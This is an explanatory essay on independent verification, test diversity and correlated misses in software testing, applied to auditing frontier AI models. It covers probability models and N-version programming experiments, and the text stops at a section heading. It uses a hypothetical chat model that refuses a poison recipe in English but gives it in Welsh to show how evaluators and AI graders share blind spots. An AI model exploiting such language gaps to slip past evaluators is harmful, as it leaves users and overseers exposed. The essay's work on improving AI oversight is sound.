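# Independent verification and test diversity in software engineering: lessons for AI evaluation

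## What it means for one tester to be independent of another

In independent verification and validation (IV&V), software is checked by an organisation separate from the one that wrote it. Customers mostly pay for this where a software error could kill people or make a mission fail. On the Trident submarine programme, for example, the US Navy had one of its laboratories write software and a second laboratory check it. The companies that build the most capable AI models now face calls for similar checks, and outside organisations already test some of those models.

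There are two different reasons to want a second tester. The developer may have an interest in not finding a problem, or in not publishing it. And any tester, however honest, overlooks things that another might catch. If three organisations test an AI model for some dangerous behaviour and none reports it, the second and third tests may add a great deal to what is known from the first, or almost nothing. Knowing that the organisations are separate is not enough to tell which.

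### Faults, failures and misses

A fault is a flaw in a program, or in an AI model's behaviour, that produces wrong results on some inputs. A failure is a wrong result on one particular input. For example, a calendar program has a fault if it treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It fails when a user asks about 2100, which is not a leap year, and it offers 29 February. The rule is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so the program can run for decades without failing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls a fault dormant until it causes an error, which is a bad internal state that may lead to a visible failure.

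An AI counterpart would be a chat model that refuses to explain how to make a certain poison when asked in English, but explains it when asked in Welsh. The gap in the model's refusals is the fault, and each Welsh reply containing the recipe is a failure. The definition depends only on inputs and outputs, so it still works even though nobody could point to a line of code that contains the fault.

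A miss is a fault that a tester did not find. The most common cause is never trying an input that triggers the fault. For example, the calendar's tester may check only dates from 1990 to 2030, or the model's evaluator may write every prompt in English. But a tester can also trigger a failure and not recognise it, and recognising it depends on the oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and observes that where no automatic procedure is adequate, the final oracle is a person. For the calendar, the oracle might be a printed almanac or a second program. If the second program also treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, the tester will try 2100, see the two outputs agree, and miss the fault. For the chat model, the oracle is often another AI model that grades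 the replies. If the grader has poor Welsh, it may mark the recipe harmless, and the evaluator will then miss a failure recorded in the test logs.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. They say that, in general, an oracle cannot be both. An unsound oracle produces misses, and an incomplete one produces false alarms.

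Verifying a program means checking that it conforms to its specification, while validating it means checking that it serves its purpose. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), drawing on an engineering standard, describes verification as checking that the software is built correctly and validation as checking that it solves the right problem. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) noted that people rarely keep the two apart in practice, but the difference affects what testers miss. If the calendar's specification reads "every fourth year is a leap year", the faulty program passes verification but fails validation. Similarly, an AI developer's policy might list the languages in which the model must refuse to give poison recipes. An evaluator who works through the list can confirm that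 the model complies without ever trying a language that isn't on it, such as Welsh. Someone validating the model would instead start by considering who might want the recipe and how they would ask for it.

A faulty specification is an example of a common cause, which is something testers share that makes them err together. Ten testers who work from the same incomplete list of languages will tend to produce a shared miss, a fault that none of them finds. NASA's analysts ask whether a system will do what it should, whether it will refrain from doing what it should not, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. The risk of a shared miss is probably greatest for the second question. Much safety testing of AI models concerns that question, and nobody can write a complete list of the things a general-purpose model should not do.

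### Independence from the developer

When engineers call a tester independent, they usually mean organisational independence, where the tester and the developer have separate staff, management and funding. The standard definition comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which split independence into technical, managerial and financial parts in an annex to the 2004 edition of its standard 1012 (IEEE, 2005).

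Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test and analysis tools. It protects against subtle errors that people overlook when they are too close to a solution. Where a separate tool would cost too much, as with a compiler or a large simulator, IEEE lets checkers share the developer's tool if they first test it for errors that could mask errors in the software. An AI evaluator is technically independent if it writes its own prompts and builds its own grader, but it loses some of that independence if it reruns the developer's test suite.

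Managerial independence means that someone outside the development organisation is responsible for the checking. The checkers choose what to examine, how and when, and they send their findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without asking for anyone's approval. This guards against developers steering the checkers away from a weak spot or withholding an unwelcome result.

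Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise, the developer could prevent a test without forbidding it, by spending the money elsewhere when the project runs late.

A checker can have one kind and lack another. The National Research Council described a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that reported to the centre's director and so stood outside the Space Shuttle programme's management, yet drew part of its checking budget from that same programme. IEEE graded five common arrangements in this way:

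| Arrangement | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation reporting to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
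| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working beside the developers | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Air Force representatives told the National Research Council that the further they removed a checking team from daily development, the longer its findings took to arrive. NASA's engineering handbook page *Software Independent Verification and Validation* still requires all three kinds of independence from whoever checks the agency's most important mission software. IEEE has revised the standard several times since 2004, and IEEE (2025) lists an edition that covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

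All three kinds measure how far a checker stands from the developer. None of them measures how far two checkers stand from each other.

### Independence of misses

The second meaning of independence is statistical. Two testers' misses are independent if one tester's missing a fault makes it no more likely that the other misses it. In symbols, for testers A and B and a given fault,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed),

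and the misses are independent when the last term is simply P(B misses).

A hypothetical example shows how much that term matters. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain fault. If their misses are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If they always miss it together, the figure is 30 per cent, and the second and third evaluators add nothing. In an intermediate case, a common cause, such as a collection of prompts that all three use, has a 20 per cent chance of hiding the fault from everyone. Otherwise, each evaluator independently misses it 12.5 per cent of the time. Each still misses the fault 30 per cent of the time overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so their individual records are the same as before. But all three now miss it together 20.2 per cent of the time, more than seven times the independent figure.

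If the fault was as likely to be present as absent before testing, and nobody raises false alarms, one clean report lowers the chance that it is present from 50 per cent to 23 per cent. Three clean reports lower it to 2.6 per cent if the misses are independent and to 17 per cent with the common cause just described, but leave it at 23 per cent if the evaluators always miss together. The same results can be expressed as an effective number of evaluators, which is how many statistically independent evaluators would give as much information as the correlated ones actually used. In the common-cause case, three evaluators give as much information as about 1.3 independent ones.

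Organisational independence does not guarantee that two testers will miss different faults. Suppose two outside laboratories have separate staff, managers and funders, and neither takes money from the developer. On paper, both fully meet IEEE's criteria for independence. But both download the same public collection of English prompts and grade the replies with the same commercial model. If the chat model gives out its recipe only in Welsh, both laboratories will miss it because they test only in English.

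The reverse case is less familiar. Two engineers on the developer's own team test the calendar program on randomly drawn dates, each using a separate random number generator, and check the results against a reliable almanac. If a fault gives a wrong answer on one date in a thousand and each engineer tries a thousand dates, each has about a 37 per cent chance of missing it. The chance that both miss it is the square of that, about 13.5 per cent. Their misses are independent for that fault because one generator's draws do not affect the other's. But the engineers share an employer, a manager and a budget, so if one of them finds the fault a week before release, the manager can tell both to keep quiet.

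So a fault can go unreported because nobody found it or because somebody found it and the finding was not passed on. Managerial and financial independence address suppressed findings, as well as tests that a developer blocks or underfunds. Technical independence is the part of IEEE's definition that bears most directly on shared misses, but even it concerns errors that the checker shares with the developer. For example, IEEE criticizes internal checking because the checkers may work from the same assumptions that hid an error from the people who made it.

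IEEE touched on the statistical question in one place. For software that a project takes over from elsewhere, it suggested writing a separate prototype and comparing the two programs' outputs. It conceded that an error in the prototype could mask a similar error in the software, but added that the likelihood of two independent sources producing similar errors "should be small or unlikely". IEEE cited no measurements to support this expectation. Anyone who counts three clean reports as three separate pieces of evidence makes the same assumption.

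### Difference of method

Diversity, a third idea, means a difference in method, and people often confuse it with both kinds of independence. One evaluator might run thousands of automated prompts against a model, another might have chemists spend a week trying to get a recipe out of it, and a third might examine its internal computations. All of them could work in the same room for the same employer. Teams that never meet may still choose the same method because they read the same textbooks or because one tool is much cheaper than the others.

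Keeping testers apart leaves diversity to chance. Popov and Littlewood, in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, contrast teams that are free to work as they like with forced diversity, where a higher authority requires the teams to work differently. A customer who hires three evaluators and lets each choose its own approach has kept them separate but has not forced diversity. To do that, the customer would have to assign one to non-English prompts, another to expert probing, and so on. This is meant to make shared misses rarer, but two methods that look very different can still miss the same faults, for instance when both rely on the same grader.

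### Who tests frontier AI models

Developers' own teams test frontier models, which are the most capable ones. In IEEE's scheme, these teams would count as internal or embedded checkers. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, and commercial firms also test frontier models, and some of these organisations have examined the same model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a developer gives more access, it is usually under a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. That influence is a shortfall in what IEEE calls managerial independence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties,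 to observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from the industry, and to set their own evaluation criteria instead of confirming the company's. The first two remedies concern only organisational independence. The third could also make auditors less likely to miss the same problems, if different auditors set different criteria.

Reuters reported on 4 December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post) that six signatories of the White House Accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had promised to set up internal teams and bring in outside auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor whose budget the developer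 controls lacks financial independence by IEEE's definition. The terms that Reuters reported also don't require the auditor to use different methods from the internal team.

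## Why separate testers tend to miss the same faults: the probability models

An outside auditor who tests an AI model in the same way as the developer's internal team will miss some of the same faults, even if the two never communicate. How many they both miss depends on how much the method's chance of finding a fault varies from one fault to another. The mathematics began in 1985 with the question of how much more reliable a system such as a flight-control computer becomes when several teams write its program separately. The result applies to testing almost unchanged.

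### Inputs that many programmers get wrong

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without contact, and the finished system runs all the programs and takes a majority vote on each output. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware. Duplicate components mostly fail because they wear out, and they wear out at different times, so engineers can multiply their failure probabilities to get the chance that they all fail. Programs, however, fail because somebody made a mistake, and two teams can make the same mistake.

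In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) treated writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. Two teams that work apart make two separate draws. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of these programs that would fail on x. The chance that both teams' programs fail on any given x is θ(x) × θ(x), so their failures on that input are independent.

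But users supply many different inputs. Writing E[ ] for the average over the inputs that arise in use, one program fails with probability E[θ], and two fail together with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much θ differs from input to input. Unless every input is equally likely to make a program fail, this variance is positive, and separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

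Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40 per cent of the time, and under another, 60 per cent. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time, rather than the 25 per cent expected if the tosses were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails makes the 60 per cent condition more likely, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too.

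The gap can be far wider. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) works through a made-up example in which programs have five possible inputs. One input accounts for 99 per cent of use, and no program fails on it. On each of the other four, between 10 and 70 per cent of possible programs fail. A single program then fails 0.58 per cent of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail together 0.0034 per cent of the time, but they actually do so 0.37 per cent of the time, about 110 times as often. If the first program fails, the input must be one of the four hard ones, and the second program fails 64 per cent of the time.

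Programs that rarely fail can still fail together. For a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote of five would cut failures about a hundredfold. If the programs failed independently, the cut would be more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, rather than the five needed under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the spread of θ for these calculations because nobody had measured it. They also showed that when more than half of programmers would get an input wrong, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

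### When the teams use different methods

Two teams may also work in different ways, for instance in different programming languages. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each method has its own function, θA or θB, and the chance that a program from each fails on the same input is

E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

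The last term, the covariance, is positive if inputs that are hard under method A tend to be hard under method B, and negative if they tend to be easy under B. When the two methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. When the covariance is negative, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In their review, Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller had calculated a positive correlation from one set of experimental data and a negative one from another, but Littlewood and colleagues called the negative case rather contrived.

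Language models make it easy to draw many programs from one population. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) did this with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and votes among five achieved 44 per cent. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30 per cent. Using different models therefore helped, as expected from the covariance formula, but the programs' failures were still far from independent. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) paired programs from 14 models and also found both gains and correlated failures. Both studies concern models that write code, and models that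 grade or probe other models could behave differently.

### From programs to testers

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same reasoning to people looking for faults in a single program. Faults take the place of inputs, and uses of a testing method take the place of programs. One use might be a batch of random tests, or a week an analyst spends reading the code. The difficulty function d(i) is the probability that a randomly chosen use of the method misses fault i.

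If two testers use the method separately, both miss fault i with probability d(i) × d(i). Nobody knows beforehand which fault the program contains, so the next step is to average over the possible faults, giving more weight to those that are more likely to be present. For a randomly chosen fault,

P(both miss, same method) = E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d) ≥ (E[d])²,

P(both miss, methods A and B) = E[dA dB] = E[dA] E[dB] + Cov(dA, dB).

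The calendar program shows how testers can be independent on each fault but not overall. The two engineers who each tried a thousand random dates had independent 37 per cent chances of missing a fault that affects one date in a thousand. Suppose the program is equally likely to contain a different fault instead. This one affects one date in 100,000, and each engineer would miss it 99 per cent of the time. Someone who doesn't know which fault is present would give each engineer a 68 per cent chance of missing it. If the engineers were independent overall, both would miss it 46 per cent of the time (68 per cent squared), but both miss it 56 per cent of the time. Separate random number generators cannot remove the difference, because the rare fault is hard to find for anyone who tests with random dates.

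An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a tester using one method has a 0.1 probability of missing each fault in the easier half and a 0.9 probability of missing each fault in the harder half. In an AI model, the easier faults might be those that show up in English, and the harder ones those that show up only in other languages. One tester misses a random fault half the time. Two testers using this method both miss it with probability (0.1² + 0.9²) / 2, or 41 per cent, instead of the 25 per cent expected if their misses were independent. If a second method has the opposite strengths, one tester using each method will both miss the fault with probability 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent, whichever half it is in.

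| Number of testers | All miss, if misses were independent | All miss, one method | All miss, two opposite methods shared out evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29.5% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% | under 0.001% |

Five testers using the same method do about as well as 1.8 independent ones, because each miss makes it more likely that the fault is a hard one. After one tester has missed it, the chance that it belongs to the hard half rises from 50 to 90 per cent, so the next tester misses it 82 per cent of the time. After four misses it is almost certainly a hard fault, and the fifth tester has little more than a one in ten chance of finding it.

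A second method can be useful without having opposite strengths to the first. If it misses each kind of fault with probability 0.5, the covariance is zero and both methods miss the same fault 25 per cent of the time, as independence predicts.

Faults also differ in how much they matter. A method might find many faults that almost never cause a failure and miss the few that cause most failures. Littlewood and colleagues therefore repeated the derivation with each fault weighted by how often it makes the program fail, and the formulas kept the same form. An evaluator of AI models could instead weight faults by the harm they would do.

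### Dividing effort between methods

A customer who can pay for two rounds of testing must choose between using one method twice and using two methods once each. The average of (dA − dB)² cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

E[dA dB] ≤ (E[dA²] + E[dB²]) / 2.

So a mixed pair never does worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs. If the unmixed pairs are equally good (E[dA²] = E[dB²]), the mixed pair does better than both unless the two methods have identical difficulty functions. Littlewood and colleagues measure how diverse two methods are by the average of (dA − dB)². Mixing reduces joint misses by exactly half this amount, relative to the average of the two unmixed pairs.

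The result extends to more methods. With five rounds and three methods, A, B and C, AABCC is better than AAABC. In general, the best plan uses every available method and spreads the rounds as evenly as possible. This holds only if the customer is indifferent between plans that differ only in the methods' labels, so that AAB is expected to do as well as AAC or BBC, and AAA as well as BBB.

Using two different methods once each can leave more faults unfound than using one of them twice. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of fault. Method A misses them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and method B with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Each method alone misses half of all faults, so a customer comparing their individual records would see no difference. But using A twice leaves 26 per cent of faults unfound, compared with 29 per cent for using each once and 41 per cent for using B twice. Repeating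 one method can be better even when the covariance between the two methods' miss probabilities is negative. When Littlewood and colleagues recalculated some data from a railway signalling experiment for a different mix of faults, repeating the better method narrowly beat combining two methods with opposite strengths.

They suggest giving the weaker method more time until the two are about equally effective, both when used once and when used twice. For AI evaluators, that might mean paying for more hours of expert probing to match a large batch of automated prompts. Choosing the right number of hours would require data on repeated use of each method.

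The rule about spreading effort also assumes that one detection is enough. That holds for testers, since a fault comes to light if any of them reports it, but not for a panel that decides by majority vote, such as three AI graders judging the same reply. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for systems that need two out of three programs to be right, and the 2001 review notes that one can construct cases where three different methods do worse than a single method used three times.

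### Sharing a set of tests

Developers usually repair the faults that testing reveals, which changes what remains to be found. Popov and Littlewood studied two programs that back each other up, each of which its developers test and then repair. Suppose someone draws the set of tests, or test suite, at random. Let ζ(x) be the probability that a program still fails on input x after testing. If each program has its own suite, both still fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they share a suite, the probability is

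ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T)),

where ξ(x, T) is the chance that a program tested with suite T still fails on x. The extra variance arises because a suite that happens to leave x unexamined leaves both programs' faults there in place. It can be as large as 0.25. That happens when half the possible suites are certain to cure failures on x and the other half certain not to, so that the two programs both fail on x half the time instead of a quarter of the time. The same reasoning should apply to two AI graders whose makers corrected them against a single benchmark, since any type of reply that the benchmark lacks would go uncorrected in both.

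Separate suites are still not always the better choice. Popov and Littlewood point out that if tests are expensive to write but cheap to run, developers can merge the two suites and run every test on both programs. Each program then gets twice the testing, and the pair will usually be more reliable even though the programs have become more alike. If running the tests is the main expense, separate suites make more sense. Their model does not show which option is better when both writing and running tests are expensive, the case they consider most realistic.

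Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, counted faults instead of failures. Bishop assumed a fixed pool of mistakes that programmers tend to make, with each team making mistake i with probability s(i). A program then has Σs(i) faults on average, and two programs have Σs(i)² faults in common, so the proportion of one program's faults that the other shares is

β = Σs(i)² / Σs(i).

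Suppose testing then removes faults from both programs until a fraction f of them remains. If both teams remove faults in the same order, as they might with a common set of tests, β stays about the same. If at least one team removes them in random order, β falls to about fβ. In this second case, if β starts at 1 per cent and testing removes nine-tenths of the faults, β falls to about 0.1 per cent.

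These results assume that how easily testing finds a fault is unrelated to how many programmers make the mistake. If testing finds the unusual mistakes first, the remaining faults are the ones most teams make, and β can rise under a common order, whereas β falls if testing finds the widespread mistakes first.

Bishop's finding that a common order leaves β unchanged is consistent with Popov and Littlewood's warning about common suites, though the two may seem to conflict. Under a common order, the number of shared faults and the total number of faults both fall to a fraction f of their original values. Under separate random removal, the number of shared faults falls to f² of its original value. Sharing the tests therefore does not raise the shared proportion, but it prevents the reduction that separate removal would have brought.

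The value of β also limits what a second program can add. If a single program fails with probability p, its shared faults make the pair fail with probability of about βp, and the unshared faults add about (1 − β)²p². Pairing therefore reduces failures by a factor of

R = 1 / (β + (1 − β)²p).

When β is 1 per cent and each program fails one time in ten, R is about 9, close to the 10 expected if the programs failed independently. When each program fails once in a million, R would be a million under independence but is only about 100. As the programs become more reliable, R levels off near 1/β.

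Bishop compared this curve with data from thousands of programming contest entries, where the measured gain did flatten at around 100. The match is encouraging, but the formula also requires that shared faults cause failures about as often as unshared ones and that unshared faults cause failures independently. Similarly, if a second tester is bound to miss 10 per cent of the faults the first one misses, adding the second tester can reduce the number of undetected faults at most tenfold.

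### Testers who communicate

All the formulas for testers assume that their misses are independent for any given fault. Testers with similar backgrounds can still meet this assumption. If two evaluators learned the same blind spots at the same university, the difficulty function already includes this as a high d(i) for certain faults. The assumption fails when something that could have turned out differently affects both of them, such as a shared choice of prompts or a tip that one passes to the other.

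Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, worked out what happens to separately developed programs in that case. Carried over to testers, their result adds a third term:

P(both miss) = E[dA] E[dB] + Cov(dA, dB) + E[covariance from shared influences, given the fault].

The new term can be positive or negative. Suppose a fault in an AI model appears in only one half of the world's languages, and each of two evaluators has time to test one half. If each tosses a coin to choose a half, both miss the fault a quarter of the time. If an adviser tosses one coin for both of them, both miss it half the time. If they agree to take different halves, one of them always finds it. In all three cases, each evaluator's own miss rate is 50 per cent.

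Salako and Strigini proved that if two teams work in statistically identical ways, replacing a shared random influence with two separate ones of the same kind never makes the pair less reliable on average. For teams that work differently, the same holds if the influence pushes both in the same direction, as when a client brings the deadline forward and makes mistakes by both teams more likely.

Giving each team its own randomly chosen tests meets the condition "of the same kind", but cancelling the shared tests does not, because each program would then be worse. Contact between teams can also correct errors in a specification, and this benefit may outweigh the loss of independence. Boeing gave a similar reason for not using separately written application software in the 777, arguing that the required isolation would have impeded communication within the development team.

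### Testers who share an oracle

A shared oracle is another common influence, and it matters more as testers are added. In the invented example with two opposite methods, suppose an AI grader also fails to recognise one fault in ten, however often the testers trigger it. If two testers share the grader, they both miss a random fault 18.1 per cent of the time. If each has a separate grader that misses its own, unrelated tenth of faults, the figure is only slightly lower, at 17.3 per cent. With ten testers split evenly between the methods, the joint miss rate is about 0.02 per cent with separate graders, but it cannot fall below 10 per cent with the shared grader, which becomes the main source of shared misses.

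In back-to-back testing, engineers avoid needing an oracle by running two programs on the same inputs and investigating any disagreement. Popov and Littlewood considered the worst case, in which the programs give identical wrong answers whenever both fail. The testers then find and repair only the failures where one program was right. Each program improves, but the pair fails as often as before, because inputs on which both programs fail never produce a disagreement.

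### Repair, lists of faults and averages

The formulas for how reliable a program becomes assume that developers remove every reported fault, whereas the formulas for how often testers miss a fault do not involve repair. In practice, a repair may be partial or introduce a new fault. For example, an AI developer might train a model to refuse the prompts in an evaluator's report, but the model might still answer reworded versions. Popov and Littlewood showed that if repairs never introduce new faults, the program's true reliability lies between its reliability before testing and the result for perfect repair, although they concede that the lower limit is not very useful.

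The models also assume a fixed list of possible faults, each with its own probability of being present. Bishop found some support for this in the contest entries, where many programmers made exactly the same mistakes. But engineers with records from only a few real projects will seldom see the same fault twice, so they cannot estimate each fault's probability. Littlewood and colleagues suggest grouping faults into classes and estimating how often each method misses each class.

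Faults need to be grouped finely enough that those in each class are about equally difficult. Otherwise, class averages understate how often two uses of one method miss the same fault. In the invented example, putting all the faults in one class gives a joint miss rate of 25 per cent instead of 41. Anyone who multiplies two testers' overall miss rates is also treating all faults as one class.

Finally, the results describe averages over many faults and many uses of a method, and a particular pair of testers may do much better or worse. The theorems rank some choices but don't give the size of the advantage. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that engineers must measure the dependence between programs, not assume a level for it. This is expensive for programs because estimating θ(x) takes many separately written versions of the same software. Estimating d(i) is easier, because an experimenter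 can plant known faults in one program, ask several dozen people to look for them, and record the share who miss each one.

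## Experiments in which separate teams wrote the same program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students write dozens of versions of one program, because hiring professionals would have been extremely expensive. This is probably the best-known experiment on N-version programming, and the paper started a dispute that lasted for years.

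### Twenty-seven programs from two universities

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results to determine whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification and wrote in Pascal. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other but let them consult any reference book.

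Before accepting a program, Knight and Leveson ran it on 200 random inputs, using a different set for each program so that no single set could filter the same faults out of all of them. They then ran the 27 accepted programs on the same million random inputs. They estimated that this many inputs corresponds to about 20 years of use, because a radar seldom detects anything unusual. For each input, a program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results, and any difference from a reference program's results counted as a failure. Earlier researchers had already run the reference program on several million inputs.

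Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

Some coincidences would happen even if the programs failed independently. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least two of the 27 fail on a given input is then

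P(two or more) = 1 − P(none) − P(exactly one),

which for small probabilities is close to the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all pairs of programs. With the failure counts that Knight and Leveson published, this comes to about 127 inputs in a million. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, gives the same number. The observed count was ten times as large. It lay 100.51 standard deviations above the expected count, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

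In one pair of programs, the one from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and the one from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would have failed together on about one input in three million.

### The mistakes that programmers shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these cases. The omission made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

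Four other programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but Knight and Leveson had given everyone a comparison function that ignores very small differences, so that harmless rounding would not look like failure. Near 0 and 180 degrees, the cosine barely changes as the angle changes, so the function can treat the cosines of two angles as equal even when it would treat the angles as different. Although the four programs shared this mistake, which caused between 71 and 206 failures in each, more than one of them failed on the same input only eight times.

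The specification is an obvious possible source of common faults, since all 27 programmers used it. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that specifications were the main source of common faults in most of the early experiments. In one of them, on reactor shutdown software, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, as did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of the faults that came from the specification.

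Knight and Leveson did not think that this explained their result. Another group had already used the specification in an experiment, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten it to remove the ambiguities that group ran into. They attributed the straight-line mistake to a poor grasp of geometry and the cosine mistake to a poor grasp of numerical analysis, and they found nothing ambiguous or missing in the specification that would account for either. They suggested that some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, as the difficulty models assume, or that compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions.

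In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later traced the failures to specific faults. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which again suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others. But some programs failed together because of apparently unrelated errors. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that certain special inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution, and that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent such failures.

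In a later NASA experiment, 20 teams wrote software for an inertial measurement system. As Bishop describes it, one part of the program had to work out which sensors were broken. Two different mistakes in that part both tended to show up when a sensor's status changed, so programs with either mistake failed in the same bursts, even though a comparison of their faults would have shown no overlap.

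Bishop also found a reason the launch program might be an extreme case. Its conditions often have the form "A or B or C". If the program gets A wrong, the error affects the answer only when B and C are both false. Errors in two programs may therefore have no effect on most inputs and cause failures on the same few. By Bishop's analysis, this could make joint failures ten or a hundred times as frequent as independence predicts, even if the underlying errors were independent. The NASA software had little scope for this effect, and its failures were still far from independent.

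Dependence can also make joint failures rarer. In a follow-up to a European project on reactor protection, researchers switched faults on in pairs and counted how often both caused a failure. Some pairs failed together much more often than independence predicts, and others much less. In the pairs with the fewest joint failures, one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two programs were never wrong at the same time. This is an observed case of the negative correlation that Littlewood and Miller's model allows, though nobody had planned it.

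### The dispute over method

Algirdas Avižienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had helped invent N-version programming. He and former students, including Michael Lyu, John Kelly and Mark Joseph, argued that Knight and Leveson had tested their own casual process rather than the real method. They objected that students had written small programs alone, as coursework, without a required development standard, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. At UCLA, two-person teams had written flight-control software in six languages under strict rules, and the 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

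In 1990 Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA researchers had never tested independence, because they had counted identical faults without measuring how often the programs failed together. Knight and Leveson also defended the quality of the students' programs in their own experiment. These failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, compared with 27 per cent in an earlier UCLA experiment, although Knight and Leveson conceded that the UCLA inputs might have been harder. Faults written by a student with more than ten years of professional experience caused failures that coincided with those of a student who had none. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which Knight and Leveson thought left the teams little room to differ.

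Their strongest evidence was the NASA experiment. Its teams followed a method close to UCLA's, Kelly was one of the researchers, and the analysis again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

That largely settles the argument about independence, but the evidence is mixed on the critics' other claim, that a stricter process would lead to fewer shared faults. Bishop reports that in a later flight-control experiment with strict rules and much heavier testing, no fault appeared in more than two of 12 programs. One fault had appeared in four of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, and another in five of NASA's 20. But majority voting among three programs cut failures about 13-fold in the flight-control experiment, or about 58-fold counting the voting system's ability to correct errors, and the figure for Knight and Leveson's programs lies between the two. The experiments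 used different problems, so nobody can tell how much of any difference came from the process.

### Whether redundancy pays without independence

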